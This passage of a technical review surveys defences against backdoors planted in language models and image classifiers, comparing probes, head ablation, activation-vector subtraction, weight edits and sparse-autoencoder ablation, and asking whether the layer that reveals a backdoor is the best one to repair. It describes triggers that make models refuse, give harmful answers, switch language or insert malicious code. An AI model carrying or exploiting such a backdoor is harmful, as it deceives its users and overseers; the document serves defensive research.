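They first trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the trigger is present from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Probes were 90% to 100% accurate at every layer from the first onwards. A probe trained on one layer also worked on neighbouring layers, and after layer 17 probes transferred well between all the layers, which suggests that the model represents the trigger in a stable form from there on. Since the trigger can be detected at nearly every layer, the defender cannot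 use probe accuracy to choose which layer to repair.

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues used the causal indirect effect in reverse. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts to get ā, put this average into a run on a clean prompt x, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output y′ became:

effect = P(y′ | x, with the head's output set to ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

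Here n is the number of tokens in y′, and the nth root adjusts for the lower probability of longer outputs. One pass gives the probability of the whole output, so the model does not have to generate any text. Most heads had almost no effect. The largest effect came from a head in layer 30 of Llama-2, which raised the probability of the refusal by about 20% per token.

This ranking finds heads that promote the backdoor, but the backdoor may not depend on them. Yu and colleagues therefore also set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. Removing up to eight heads often changed little, and the large drops usually came from removing 16 or 32.

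### Subtracting a backdoor vector

The same heads provide another way to intervene. Yu and colleagues add up the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads to get a backdoor vector, which is a list of activations and not of weights as in ProtoPurify. They then subtract it from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in a single layer l:

V = Σ ā over the top 32 heads

h_l → h_l − V

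Adding the vector to clean prompts raised the ASR from zero to between 26.56% and 100%, so the vector can set off the backdoor without a trigger. Vectors made from 32 random heads had little effect in either direction. The table gives the ASR on triggered prompts, in per cent.

| Model | Backdoor | No intervention | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
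| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100.00 | 29.03 | 9.68 | 1.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100.00 | 98.44 | 69.53 | 4.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | 75.78 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.94 | 59.68 | 30.65 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100.00 | 82.42 | 90.62 | 25.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 78.91 | 66.80 | 54.30 | 55.86 |

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML 2026 version of this work, Yu, Zhou and colleagues state that removing about 3% of heads cuts the ASR by over 90% and that the vector can bring it to about zero. The first claim holds for only two of the six rows, both on Llama-2. Fixed refusals persisted in both models after 32 heads were removed, and in Qwen the ASR was higher with 32 heads removed than with 16. One possible reason is that the ranking tests heads one at a time, so it can miss heads that substitute for each other.

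The vector did better, bringing the ASR below 5% in four rows, but it left more than half of the harmful answers in Qwen. The results in the last column are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from whichever layer gave the lowest ASR on the test prompts. Subtraction worked best around layers 16 and 17 and had almost no effect after layer 27. Yu and colleagues did not report how either intervention affects the model's ordinary answers.

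### Whether good answers return

Yu and colleagues counted an attack with the fixed-refusal backdoor as successful only if the reply contained the exact phrase "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that refuses in slightly different words therefore counts as repaired. In 2026, an independent researcher reproduced the experiments on this backdoor and got similar attack success rates, but also checked whether the model answered the question.

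A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted each reply into one of four groups: good, strange (a correct answer with irrelevant additions or small errors), wrong, or refused. To check these labels, the researcher labelled 280 replies by hand and, after reviewing the disagreements, put Gemini's accuracy at 95.4% and the human accuracy at 96.1%.

Removing heads did much worse on this measure. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of new triggered prompts. The exact phrase appeared in about 65% of replies, but most of the others were also refusals, such as ones beginning "We are sorry". In Qwen, removing heads brought back some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

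Removing heads also harmed answers to prompts without the trigger, and both models began to refuse harmless requests. Qwen's answers to these prompts began to get worse with two heads removed, before its answers to triggered prompts had improved much. In either model, removing any number of heads failed to give a useful repair without this damage.

For the vector, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

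BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share of good answers without the trigger)

BASR is zero if the repaired model answers triggered prompts as well as ordinary ones, and 100% if it gives no good answers to triggered prompts. Llama-2 gave good answers to 65.63% of ordinary prompts and, after the best repair, to 30.47% of triggered ones. Its BASR was 1 − 30.47/65.63, or about 54%.

| Model | Success by the exact phrase | Success by good answers |
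|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 28% |

The best layer also depended on the measure. Layer 20 was the best place to subtract the vector in Llama-2 when judged by ASR, which counted only the attacker's exact phrase. But 69.5% of the replies there were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which differs from that phrase by only a few words. Layer 11 was the better choice, with about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

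The reproduction covers two models, one backdoor and 256 prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. A fixed refusal is especially easy to miscount because a model can refuse in many ways. For the harmful-answer backdoor, Yu and colleagues instead counted any reply without a refusal word as a successful attack. That measure could understate a repair if the model writes nonsense, but it would also give a good score to a model that refuses everything. The new figures may slightly overstate how well the vector works, since they too use the layer that did best on the test prompts.

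### Protecting refusals while removing the backdoor

Subtracting a vector requires an extra step each time the model runs. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, apply a similar idea by permanently changing the weights. Their method assumes the defender already knows the trigger. In each layer from 12 to 34, they find the backdoor's direction b from the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary responses. They then change the weights so that the layer no longer writes anything along b into the residual stream.

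The difficulty is that this direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. When Kim and colleagues simply removed the backdoor direction, the model gave more harmful answers. Protecting one refusal direction was not enough, because most of the overlap was with others, so their method, NEEDLE, protects four. If R holds these directions and W is a table of weights that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

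u = b − RRᵀb

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

The vector u is the part of b that is orthogonal to the refusal directions. Suppose b is (0.6, 0.8), the only refusal direction is (1, 0), and the layer writes (2, 1). Removing b directly would change the output to (0.8, −0.6), cutting the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of u = (0, 0.8), which gives (2, −1.5). This output has no component along b, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and its refusal component is still 2.

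Each edit changes what later layers receive, so NEEDLE works upwards from layer 12 and measures the activations again after every layer. It also adjusts each MLP to correct any remaining drift in the refusal directions. NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR of the defences tested, with 0% on attacks that make a model insert malicious code, and it changed the model's ordinary outputs least. These results support repairing a band of layers, although NEEDLE's task is much easier than ProtoPurify's because the trigger is known.

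### Moving an unknown backdoor towards known ones

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse* (October 2025), tries to move the attacker's backdoor before looking for it, whereas the earlier methods look for it where the attacker left it. The defender plants two new backdoors in the suspect model, choosing two triggers that both produce the harmless reply "What can I say". An added training loss makes the final-layer activations for the two triggers more similar.

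In the tests, the attacker's unknown trigger joined the same cluster and also began to produce the defender's reply. The researchers think the strong training signal for the new backdoors overwrites the old response. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer correctly when the known triggers appear. This also corrects the model's response to the unknown trigger, because that trigger now behaves in much the same way.

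Head ablation suggests that the backdoors also come to share layers. In a Qwen2.5-7B model, the attacker's backdoor was most sensitive to ablation in layer 18 before the defender's training. Afterwards it was most sensitive in layer 4, as were the new backdoors. The table gives the average drop in ASR when the researchers disabled one head in a layer, and shows a similar shift in another model, which had learned its backdoor from poisoned human feedback.

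| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting new backdoors | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
| After | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

A layer score is therefore valid only for the weights used to compute it. A defender who picked layers 5 and 11 before this training and repaired them afterwards would have missed the layers that mattered most by then.

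Across three models and three triggers, Locphylax cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 97% to 4.41%, while average accuracy on film reviews rose slightly in each model. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of about 74%. Locphylax worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, leaving an ASR of 23.07%. The defender's triggers in these tests were words and phrases, so the method may work well only when the attacker's trigger resembles them.

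### Aligning anomalous heads

Jin and colleagues (AAAI 2026) repair heads without setting them to zero. They noticed that a trigger makes many heads attend to the same parts of the prompt. They measured this by computing the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of each pair of heads. In Llama-2 with a BadNets backdoor, the top 1% of pairs had similarities above 0.915 on clean prompts and above 0.992 on triggered ones. For a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, this cutoff rose from 0.885 to 0.972.

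Similar attention alone does not prove that a head is part of the backdoor, so Jin and colleagues combine it with a gradient-based measure of the head's importance, G:

S = 1 − [α × (highest similarity to another head) + (1 − α) × G/G_max]

A head is suspicious if S is below a threshold τ and safe if S is above 1 − τ. With α at 0.5 and τ at 0.3, a head with a similarity of 0.98 and a relative importance of 0.90 has an S of 0.06, so it is suspicious. A head with a similarity of 0.40 and a relative importance of 0.10 has an S of 0.75, so it is safe. Greater importance lowers S, so the formula can also penalise heads that matter for ordinary work.

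The repair trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones:

L = Σ ‖A_h − A_safe‖², summed over the suspicious heads h

It then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times higher for safe heads than for suspicious ones. This lets the model recover accuracy without retraining the suspicious heads much. The table gives percentages averaged over the attacks and tasks.

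| Model and task | Cases | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classification | 10 | 94.9 → 16.0 | 90.1 → 89.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, classification | 10 | 82.9 → 24.0 | 82.5 → 82.1 |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, text generation | 12 | 93.4 → 17.1 | 93.4 → 90.5 |

The method preserves accuracy well but leaves a working backdoor in most cases. Only two of the 32 results have an ASR below 10%, the limit that Song and colleagues set.

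Both alignment and fine-tuning are necessary. For BERT with a BadNets backdoor on film reviews, alignment alone gave an ASR of 18.36% but lowered accuracy from 92.65% to 83.39%. Fine-tuning alone kept accuracy at 92.39% but left an ASR of 53.37%. Together they gave an ASR of 11.23% and an accuracy of 91.09%. The accuracy lost through alignment suggests that the suspicious heads also helped classify clean reviews.

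In use, the method monitors incoming prompts and starts a repair when one makes many attention heads behave alike. The repair can therefore begin only after someone has used the trigger, as with the Shapley-based pruning of image classifiers.

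## Whether the layer that reveals a backdoor is the best place to remove it

A defender who scores layers and repairs the highest-scoring one assumes that the backdoor is concentrated enough for some layers to matter much more than others, and that the layer where a backdoor is easiest to detect is also the layer where a repair works best. Researchers dispute both assumptions, and the best evidence comes from studies that measured detection and control in the same network.

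### How concentrated a backdoor is

Early work on language models suggested that a few early layers carry the backdoor. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) planted a backdoor in GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million weights) that made it write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. They replaced the output of one MLP or attention block at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. They measured attack success as the average toxicity of the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

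The score was 0.29 before any change. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing any attention block after the first layer left it at 0.23 or higher. Replacing the first MLP brought it to zero, but the model no longer wrote coherent text. Replacements after layer 8 had little effect. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that early MLPs matter most, but no single MLP held the whole backdoor. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together left a score of 0.12, hardly better than the 0.13 for layer 3 alone.

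Another of their experiments suggests that this kind of ranking reveals little about where to act. They froze the weights of one MLP while planting the backdoor, to see whether this made the model harder to poison. Freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered the score to between 0.12 and 0.14. This was at least as large a drop as from freezing layer 2, even though replacing the later layers in the finished model had done almost nothing. Freezing prevents a backdoor instead of repairing one, and this backdoor was weak to begin with, so the result is only suggestive.

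More recent work uses Gaperon, the family of English-French models from the language-switching experiments described earlier. Its developers planted the harmless French and German triggers, each a three-word Latin phrase, during the original training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* searches for the attention heads responsible for the switch in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The researchers averaged each head's output over prompts with the real trigger, inserted the average into a run with a fake trigger of the same length, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing prompts that began in the target language with prompts that began in English. This gave them two lists of ten heads for each model and language, one for the trigger and one for ordinary language.

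They compared the lists A and B with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two lists of ten share five heads, they contain 15 different heads and J is 5/15, or 0.33. J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared between three and six heads. Random lists would have an expected J below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, relied on many of the same heads, so the overlap is not just a side effect of the poisoning.

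The backdoor therefore reuses parts of the model that normally control its output language. A defender looking for unusual components may overlook these heads, and deleting them may damage ordinary writing. When the researchers disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text with or without the trigger, but French predictions hardly changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that extensive French training gave these models other ways to produce the same output. If so, a head can rank highly even though the model can do without it.

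The study also found that the trigger's representation forms in the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth, while most of the trigger heads are in the upper layers. Both results come from patching, but the first shows where the model recognises the phrase and the second shows where it selects the output language.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced these steps for the French trigger in the 8-billion-weight model, which has layers numbered 0 to 31. They corrupted the trigger, restored one component to its original value, and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

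recovery = (D_restored − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted)

D is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. If D is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the trigger corrupted and 3.2 after the restoration, recovery is 3.7 of the 6 points lost, or about 62%.

How concentrated the backdoor looks depends on the stage:

- **Recognition:** In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position in the text. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest accounted for 20% to 25% together.
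- **Transmission:** The residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers at that one position. Most layers there add nothing to it, although the attention block in layer 17 had an uncertain effect of about 22%.
- **Output:** The last MLP turns the signal into French, with a recovery of about 62%.

Corrupting the last position at any single layer removed about 95% or more of the preference for French. The last position is therefore a bottleneck for the backdoor at every layer, which doesn't help in choosing a layer to repair. It is also a poor target because it carries information the model needs to continue the text, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense.

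Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French text from English. Around layers 17 to 26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though corrupting the backdoor signal there stopped the switch to French. The researchers suggest that the signal is at right angles to the direction that normally represents French, but their measurements weaken that explanation because the French direction is poorly defined in those layers. Either way, a defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

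Patching scores also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when random noise had replaced the trigger and 47% when common English words had replaced it. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

### Features that detect and features that control

Since disabling the whole bottleneck is too crude, Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller pieces of it with their sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a list of activations x as

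x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

where b is a fixed offset, hⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ is the direction that the feature adds.

The researchers compared the features' activity on 5,000 triggered prompts, 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of the models' ordinary training text. The translations are an important control because a feature that responds whenever the model moves into French isn't specific to the trigger. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

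F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. They then tested whether up to ten of the highest-scoring features controlled the output language. In the ablation test, they set the features' strengths to zero and let the model continue from the rebuilt activations. They counted this test only if the model still produced the target language at least half the time when it ran on the rebuilt activations without ablation, because an autoencoder's errors alone can break a backdoor. In the steering test, they added one feature's direction to English prompts without a trigger and checked whether the model switched language.

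The table gives results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model. Each row comes from a single autoencoder, tested on 100 prompts.

| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Target-language outputs before and after ablation (%) | Target-language outputs from steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 97 → 100 | 1 |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 100 → 98 | 1 |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82 → 3 | 89 |
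| German | Attention | 1.000 | 93 → 96 | 0 |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 94 → 90 | 0 |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92 → 0 | 0 |

A defender who chose by F1 score would have had no reason to prefer the residual stream, yet only residual-stream features controlled the behaviour. After these features were removed, 89% of continuations for the French trigger and 97% for the German trigger were in English. Antoun and colleagues did not measure the quality of the English.

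The German results also show that stopping a backdoor can be easier than imitating it. Ablation stopped the backdoor, but one direction was not enough to start it, which may be because German made up less than 1% of the training text. The ablation result matters more for repair. In this autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers, so a repair aimed at one might also affect the other.

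The layer where a trigger is easier to detect can also be the worse one to ablate. In the 1-billion-weight model, the best F1 for detecting the German trigger was 0.853 at layer 8 and 0.246 at layer 12. But ablation lowered the share of German outputs by at most 4 percentage points at layer 8, compared with up to 86 at layer 12.

But a repair can fail because of the autoencoder rather than the layer. At layer 15 of the larger model, autoencoders trained on the ordinary text mixture gave a best F1 of 0.946 for German, but ablation lowered German outputs by at most 2 points. When the researchers raised the share of triggered examples in the training data from about 0.02% to 1%, the best F1 rose to 1.000 and the largest drop to 92 points. The layer was the same and the earlier detectors were nearly as good, so the earlier failure came from the autoencoders. In these comparisons between layers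 and training sets, the best F1 and the largest drop may come from different autoencoders.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to train the autoencoder without it. Antoun and colleagues tried this, and at layer 26 the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17. Ablation still lowered French outputs from 75% to 39%, and German outputs from 92% to 39%. At layer 15 the detectors reached F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. However, the residual-stream autoencoders that steered best there broke the backdoor just by rebuilding the activations, so the effect of ablation could not be measured separately.

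### Why middle layers of the residual stream give more control

The route that Kulumba and colleagues traced explains most of this pattern. By layer 15, earlier heads have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream. The layer's attention block and MLP read from that stream, so their outputs change when the trigger is present and are excellent for detecting it. But both only add their outputs to a stream that already carries the signal.

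Suppose the signal has a strength of 10 when it reaches layer 15, the MLP there adds 0.5, and the model outputs French whenever the strength at the last layer is above 5. Deleting the MLP's contribution leaves a strength of 10, so the model still switches to French. Removing the whole signal from the residual stream just after layer 15 reduces its strength to 0, so the model doesn't switch unless a later layer rebuilds the signal.

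This also makes the comparison unequal, because ablation in the residual stream removes what all the layers up to that point have contributed, while ablation in an MLP removes one layer's contribution. The results favour the residual stream as a place to change activations, but they do not show which weights to edit. A permanent repair would have to change the weights that write the signal, and these may be in many layers. NEEDLE, for example, edits every layer from 12 to 34.

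By the last layers, the signal has largely become an ordinary decision to write French. Antoun and colleagues computed each feature's attribution score by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the model's preference for French. A feature in the last layer can therefore score highly just because it is active whenever the model writes French and feeds almost directly into the logits. The best detector at layer 31 had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, for an F1 of 0.32, and the tokens it promoted were mostly common French words. Removing the three candidate features at that layer did not reduce French output, and steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time.

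Attribution did little to narrow the search elsewhere either. Across the larger model's layers, 63 of the 80 candidate features ranked among the top 20 by attribution on at least half the prompts.

Studies of other behaviours have found the same gap, but not always in the same direction. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found that a probe could read whether an AI agent would ask the user a question or act on its own well before the depth at which intervening on the probe's direction affected that decision. This held in five families of models, though the depth at which the intervention worked differed between them. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports the opposite order for a model's representation of how many digits a number has. An intervention at layer 5 of Llama-3-8B changed the model's confidence by 0.621, but one at layer 16, where the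 representation was much clearer, changed it by only 0.018. A defender therefore cannot find the best layer to repair by always moving a few layers earlier, or always a few layers later, than the one that best reveals the backdoor.

### How the best depth varies between attacks

In image classifiers, the clearest evidence comes from a method that repairs activations while the network is running. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, estimate the average shift that a trigger causes at layer l from N pairs of clean and triggered pictures:

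b_l = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_l(x̃ᵢ) − h_l(xᵢ)]

Here h_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l for picture x, and x̃ is the picture with the trigger. When a triggered picture arrives, FIRE subtracts the shift and lets the remaining layers continue as usual:

h_l → h_l − αb_l

The strength α is normally 1. To compare depths, the researchers used 100 pairs made with the real trigger and applied the repair at each of five points, after the first convolutional layer and after each of the network's four blocks. They tested seven attacks in three set-ups, for a total of 21 backdoored networks.

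The table gives the percentage of triggered pictures that a PreActResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to their true class. This measure is stricter than the attack success rate, which falls even if the network labels a triggered frog as a ship instead of the target class, airplane. Bpp is an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in a picture.

| Attack | No repair | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Clean accuracy |
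|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 91.8 |
| Blend | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 | 93.6 |
| Bpp | 0.4 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 | 91.0 |
| WaNet | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 | 91.2 |
| Input-aware | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 | 91.3 |

Blend is easiest to undo at the start of the network, WaNet in the middle and the input-aware attack at the end. Almost any depth works for BadNets. Five of the seven attacks had the same best depth in all three set-ups. In 10 of the 21 networks, repair at the best depth brought accuracy on triggered pictures to within one point of clean accuracy.

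Ahlers and colleagues contrast this with the critical-layer study by Jebreel and colleagues, which found backdoors most visible in the second half of the network. For example, FIRE countered the WaNet attack best when applied after the second of four blocks, while Jebreel and colleagues' detector detected it only in later layers. The two studies used different networks, so their layer depths do not match exactly. The input-aware attack is a partial exception, since both detection and repair worked best in later layers.

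A small example shows how the layer where a backdoor is most visible can be a worse place to repair it. Suppose an early layer has three features, for frogs, ships and the trigger. A clean frog is (1, 0, 0) and a triggered frog is (1, 0, 1). A clean ship is (0, 1, 0) and a triggered ship is (0, 1, 1). The trigger shifts both by (0, 0, 1), and subtracting that shift restores their clean features exactly.

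At a later layer, the features stand for frogs, ships and airplanes, and both triggered pictures have the activation (0, 0, 1). The trigger shifts the frog's activation by (−1, 0, 1) and the ship's by (0, −1, 1), an average of (−0.5, −0.5, 1). Subtracting this average from the triggered activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for both pictures. The network no longer classifies them as airplanes, but it cannot distinguish the frog from the ship. The distance between clean and triggered activations is √2 at this layer and 1 at the earlier one, so selecting the layer with the largest distance would pick the later one.

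Repair can also fail if it is applied at too early a layer. WaNet's effect on early activations varies from picture to picture, so subtracting the average effect does little. With the input-aware attack, the network seems to turn the different triggers into a common signal only near its final layers. Ahlers and colleagues therefore suggest repairing at the earliest layer where the trigger causes a consistent shift, before later layers discard the picture's real content.

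FIRE's results apply most directly to repairs that subtract a fixed direction from activations. The best layer for pruning or fine-tuning might be different, because those repairs can respond to more than the average shift. The study also covers only image classifiers.

### The precedent from editing facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a study of factual knowledge, casts doubt on choosing a layer to edit by locating where information is stored. Earlier researchers had used a patching method called causal tracing to decide which layers to edit, and their edits worked well. Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing result for a particular fact predicted how well an edit would work at each layer. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

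Causal tracing begins by adding noise to the subject of a sentence. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands, and the noise lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54%. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

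Hase and colleagues edited facts with a rank-one method that replaces the true answer with a false one. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers.

They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Editing the same layer every time would therefore have worked better than following the trace.

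The first result has a weakness because the edits averaged above 96% success at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation probably came from that one poor layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to removing a backdoor. Across all five problems and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

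The clearest positive relation came from an editing problem designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. The paper's explanation is that tracing finds where a fact is present during a run, while an edit's success depends on where a change can override that fact. Information accumulates across the layers, so an edit in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others.

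When editing facts, one range of layers worked well nearly every time, but FIRE's results suggest that no single depth does for repairing backdoors. By a rough calculation from the seven attacks on the CIFAR-10 network in the table, depth alone accounts for about 5% of the variation in repaired accuracy, the attack alone for 34%, and the particular combination of the two for 61%. Always repairing after the second block, the best fixed choice, gives an average accuracy of 72%, while choosing the best depth for each attack gives 88%. A score that predicted the right depth would therefore be useful for backdoors, although Hase and colleagues found little use for one with facts.

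### Scoring the planned repair instead of the backdoor

Researchers who favour locating the layer first can accept most of this evidence but blame it on the use of scores built for detection. They can argue that a defender should instead estimate what the planned repair would do at each layer. Yang and colleagues designed their score for the rank-one edit this way, and it picked the best layer in nine of 12 networks.

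A broader comparison by Drechsel and Herbold (2026), *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, gives this reply some independent support. Across ten language models and 15 tasks, they built directions for chosen concepts, such as the gender of a pronoun, from either differences in activations or gradients of the training loss. Overall, the activation differences were better for detecting a concept, and the gradients were better for changing the model's behaviour.

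An example with two activations, p and q, shows why. The output is 2p, so q has no effect. If a concept changes p by 1 and q by 5, the difference (1, 5) is a strong sign of the concept but points mostly along q, so a step of length 1 in that direction changes the output by only about 0.4. A step of the same length along the gradient, (2, 0), changes the output by 2.

Gradients are not always reliable, as the high attributions at layer 31 of Gaperon show. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but removing a feature is a large change, and other parts of the network may compensate for it. Drechsel and Herbold also compared ways to build a direction, not ways to choose a layer, and they did not study backdoors.

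The reply is plausible, but no one has tested it directly. Yang and colleagues did not compare their score with a detection score, and SHARPEN's comparison with random neurons tested its choice of neurons, not its choice of layers. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing problem to match the tracing method, tracing predicted editing success only slightly better, so a score that resembles the repair may not predict whether the repair works.

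### A test that would settle the dispute

The direct test is to repair each layer of many backdoored networks separately and see which score best predicts the results. The networks should include attacks whose best depths differ, such as Blend, WaNet and the input-aware attack, and each repair should change only that layer's weights. The competing scores, all computed before any repair, would be the distance between clean and triggered activations, the size of the attributions, the Shapley comparison with a clean network, the effect of ablation, and the score based on the planned edit.

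The analysis could extend the one that Hase and colleagues used. Let R be the result of repairing layer l in network a, and let s be the layer's score:

R(a, l) = μ_a + β_l + γ s(a, l) + error

The term μ_a allows for some backdoors being harder to repair than others, and β_l allows for some layers being better to repair on average. With both terms included, the equation measures how much the score adds. This is a stricter test than checking whether repairs at high-scoring layers usually work well, because a score could pass that check just by being higher in the second half of every network.

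The result R should be the share of triggered inputs that get the right answer, compared at equal clean accuracy. The choice of measure matters because the best layer in Llama-2 moved from 20 to 11 when a researcher counted good answers instead of occurrences of the attacker's exact phrase. The experimenter should also test pruning, rank-one edits and fine-tuning separately, since a score may predict one kind of repair and not another.

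FIRE already provides part of this work, with 105 results from repairing 21 networks at five depths each. Someone could compute the scores for the same networks without repeating the repairs. This would test the scores only for repairs that change activations rather than weights.

If the score based on the planned edit explained much more than the detection scores, the researchers who locate first would be right, and defenders should stop choosing layers by how visible the backdoor is in them. If the layer terms β explained nearly everything, as they did for facts, a defender could use the same layer every time and skip the scoring. If repair worked about equally well at every layer, it would be better to choose by clean accuracy, as in the D3 experiment that applied its distance term to one layer at a time.

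## What repair costs on clean data

Most repairs that stop a trigger from working also make the network perform somewhat worse on clean data. Researchers usually measure this loss by overall clean accuracy, which can hide large drops in individual classes.

### Why removing a trigger damages normal performance

One cause is that the backdoor and the normal task share neurons or features. In *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), researchers trained a classifier on poisoned traffic signs, using features from a pre-trained image encoder, and then tried to repair only the classifier. They tested FT-SAM and also I-BAU, which searches for patterns that act like triggers and trains the network to ignore them. Neither gave a satisfactory result with any amount of clean data. The researchers attribute the failure to tangled features, which also caused classifier retraining to fail at low poisoning rates.

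The target class is especially exposed, as Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, found. When the defender knows the trigger, their method averages the network's activations on triggered pictures and standardises them within each layer, so that z = 0 is an average activation and z = 2 is two standard deviations above it. Each weight θ in the later half of the network then becomes

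θ′ = θ(1 − 0.5z)

A weight matched with an average activation keeps its value, and one matched with z = 2 becomes zero.

On CIFAR-10, with birds as the target class, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 94.53% to zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 65.49%, but accuracy on real birds fell to zero. The trigger probably works by producing activations that normally mean "bird", so suppressing them also stops the network from recognising real birds. A network trained from scratch on clean data labelled 60.55% of birds correctly. Getting all of those wrong would lower overall accuracy by about six points, so this one class can account for the whole drop.

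Restoring accuracy on the class can also restore the backdoor. A short round of fine-tuning brought accuracy on birds back to 42.07% but raised the ASR to 9.79%. In a VGG16 network, when the defender did not know the trigger, the same step raised accuracy on birds from zero to 57.83% and the ASR from zero to 92.17%.

Fine-tuning on few examples itself damages a network, because the weights shift to fit those examples and nothing preserves the rest of the network's behaviour. When Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network on five clean pictures, accuracy fell to 10.01%, which is chance level. With 5,000 pictures, it reached only 52.57%. They had reused the original training settings, which are harsh for a network that is already trained. In tests by Song and colleagues, gentler fine-tuning on 2,500 pictures lowered accuracy by only 0.56 points against BadNets.

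Edits to a layer can also change its output for inputs similar to the targeted ones. In the earlier rank-one edit example, the clean frog's key overlapped with the triggered frog's, so the output for the clean frog changed by a fifth as much.

### The trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy

Most repairs have an adjustable strength, such as the share of neurons to prune. Plotting the ASR against clean performance at different strengths gives the repair's trade-off curve. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports several points on such a curve for a model that generates small molecules, where clean performance is the share of generated molecules that are valid. Each repair included a little fine-tuning after pruning.

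| Share pruned | ASR | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
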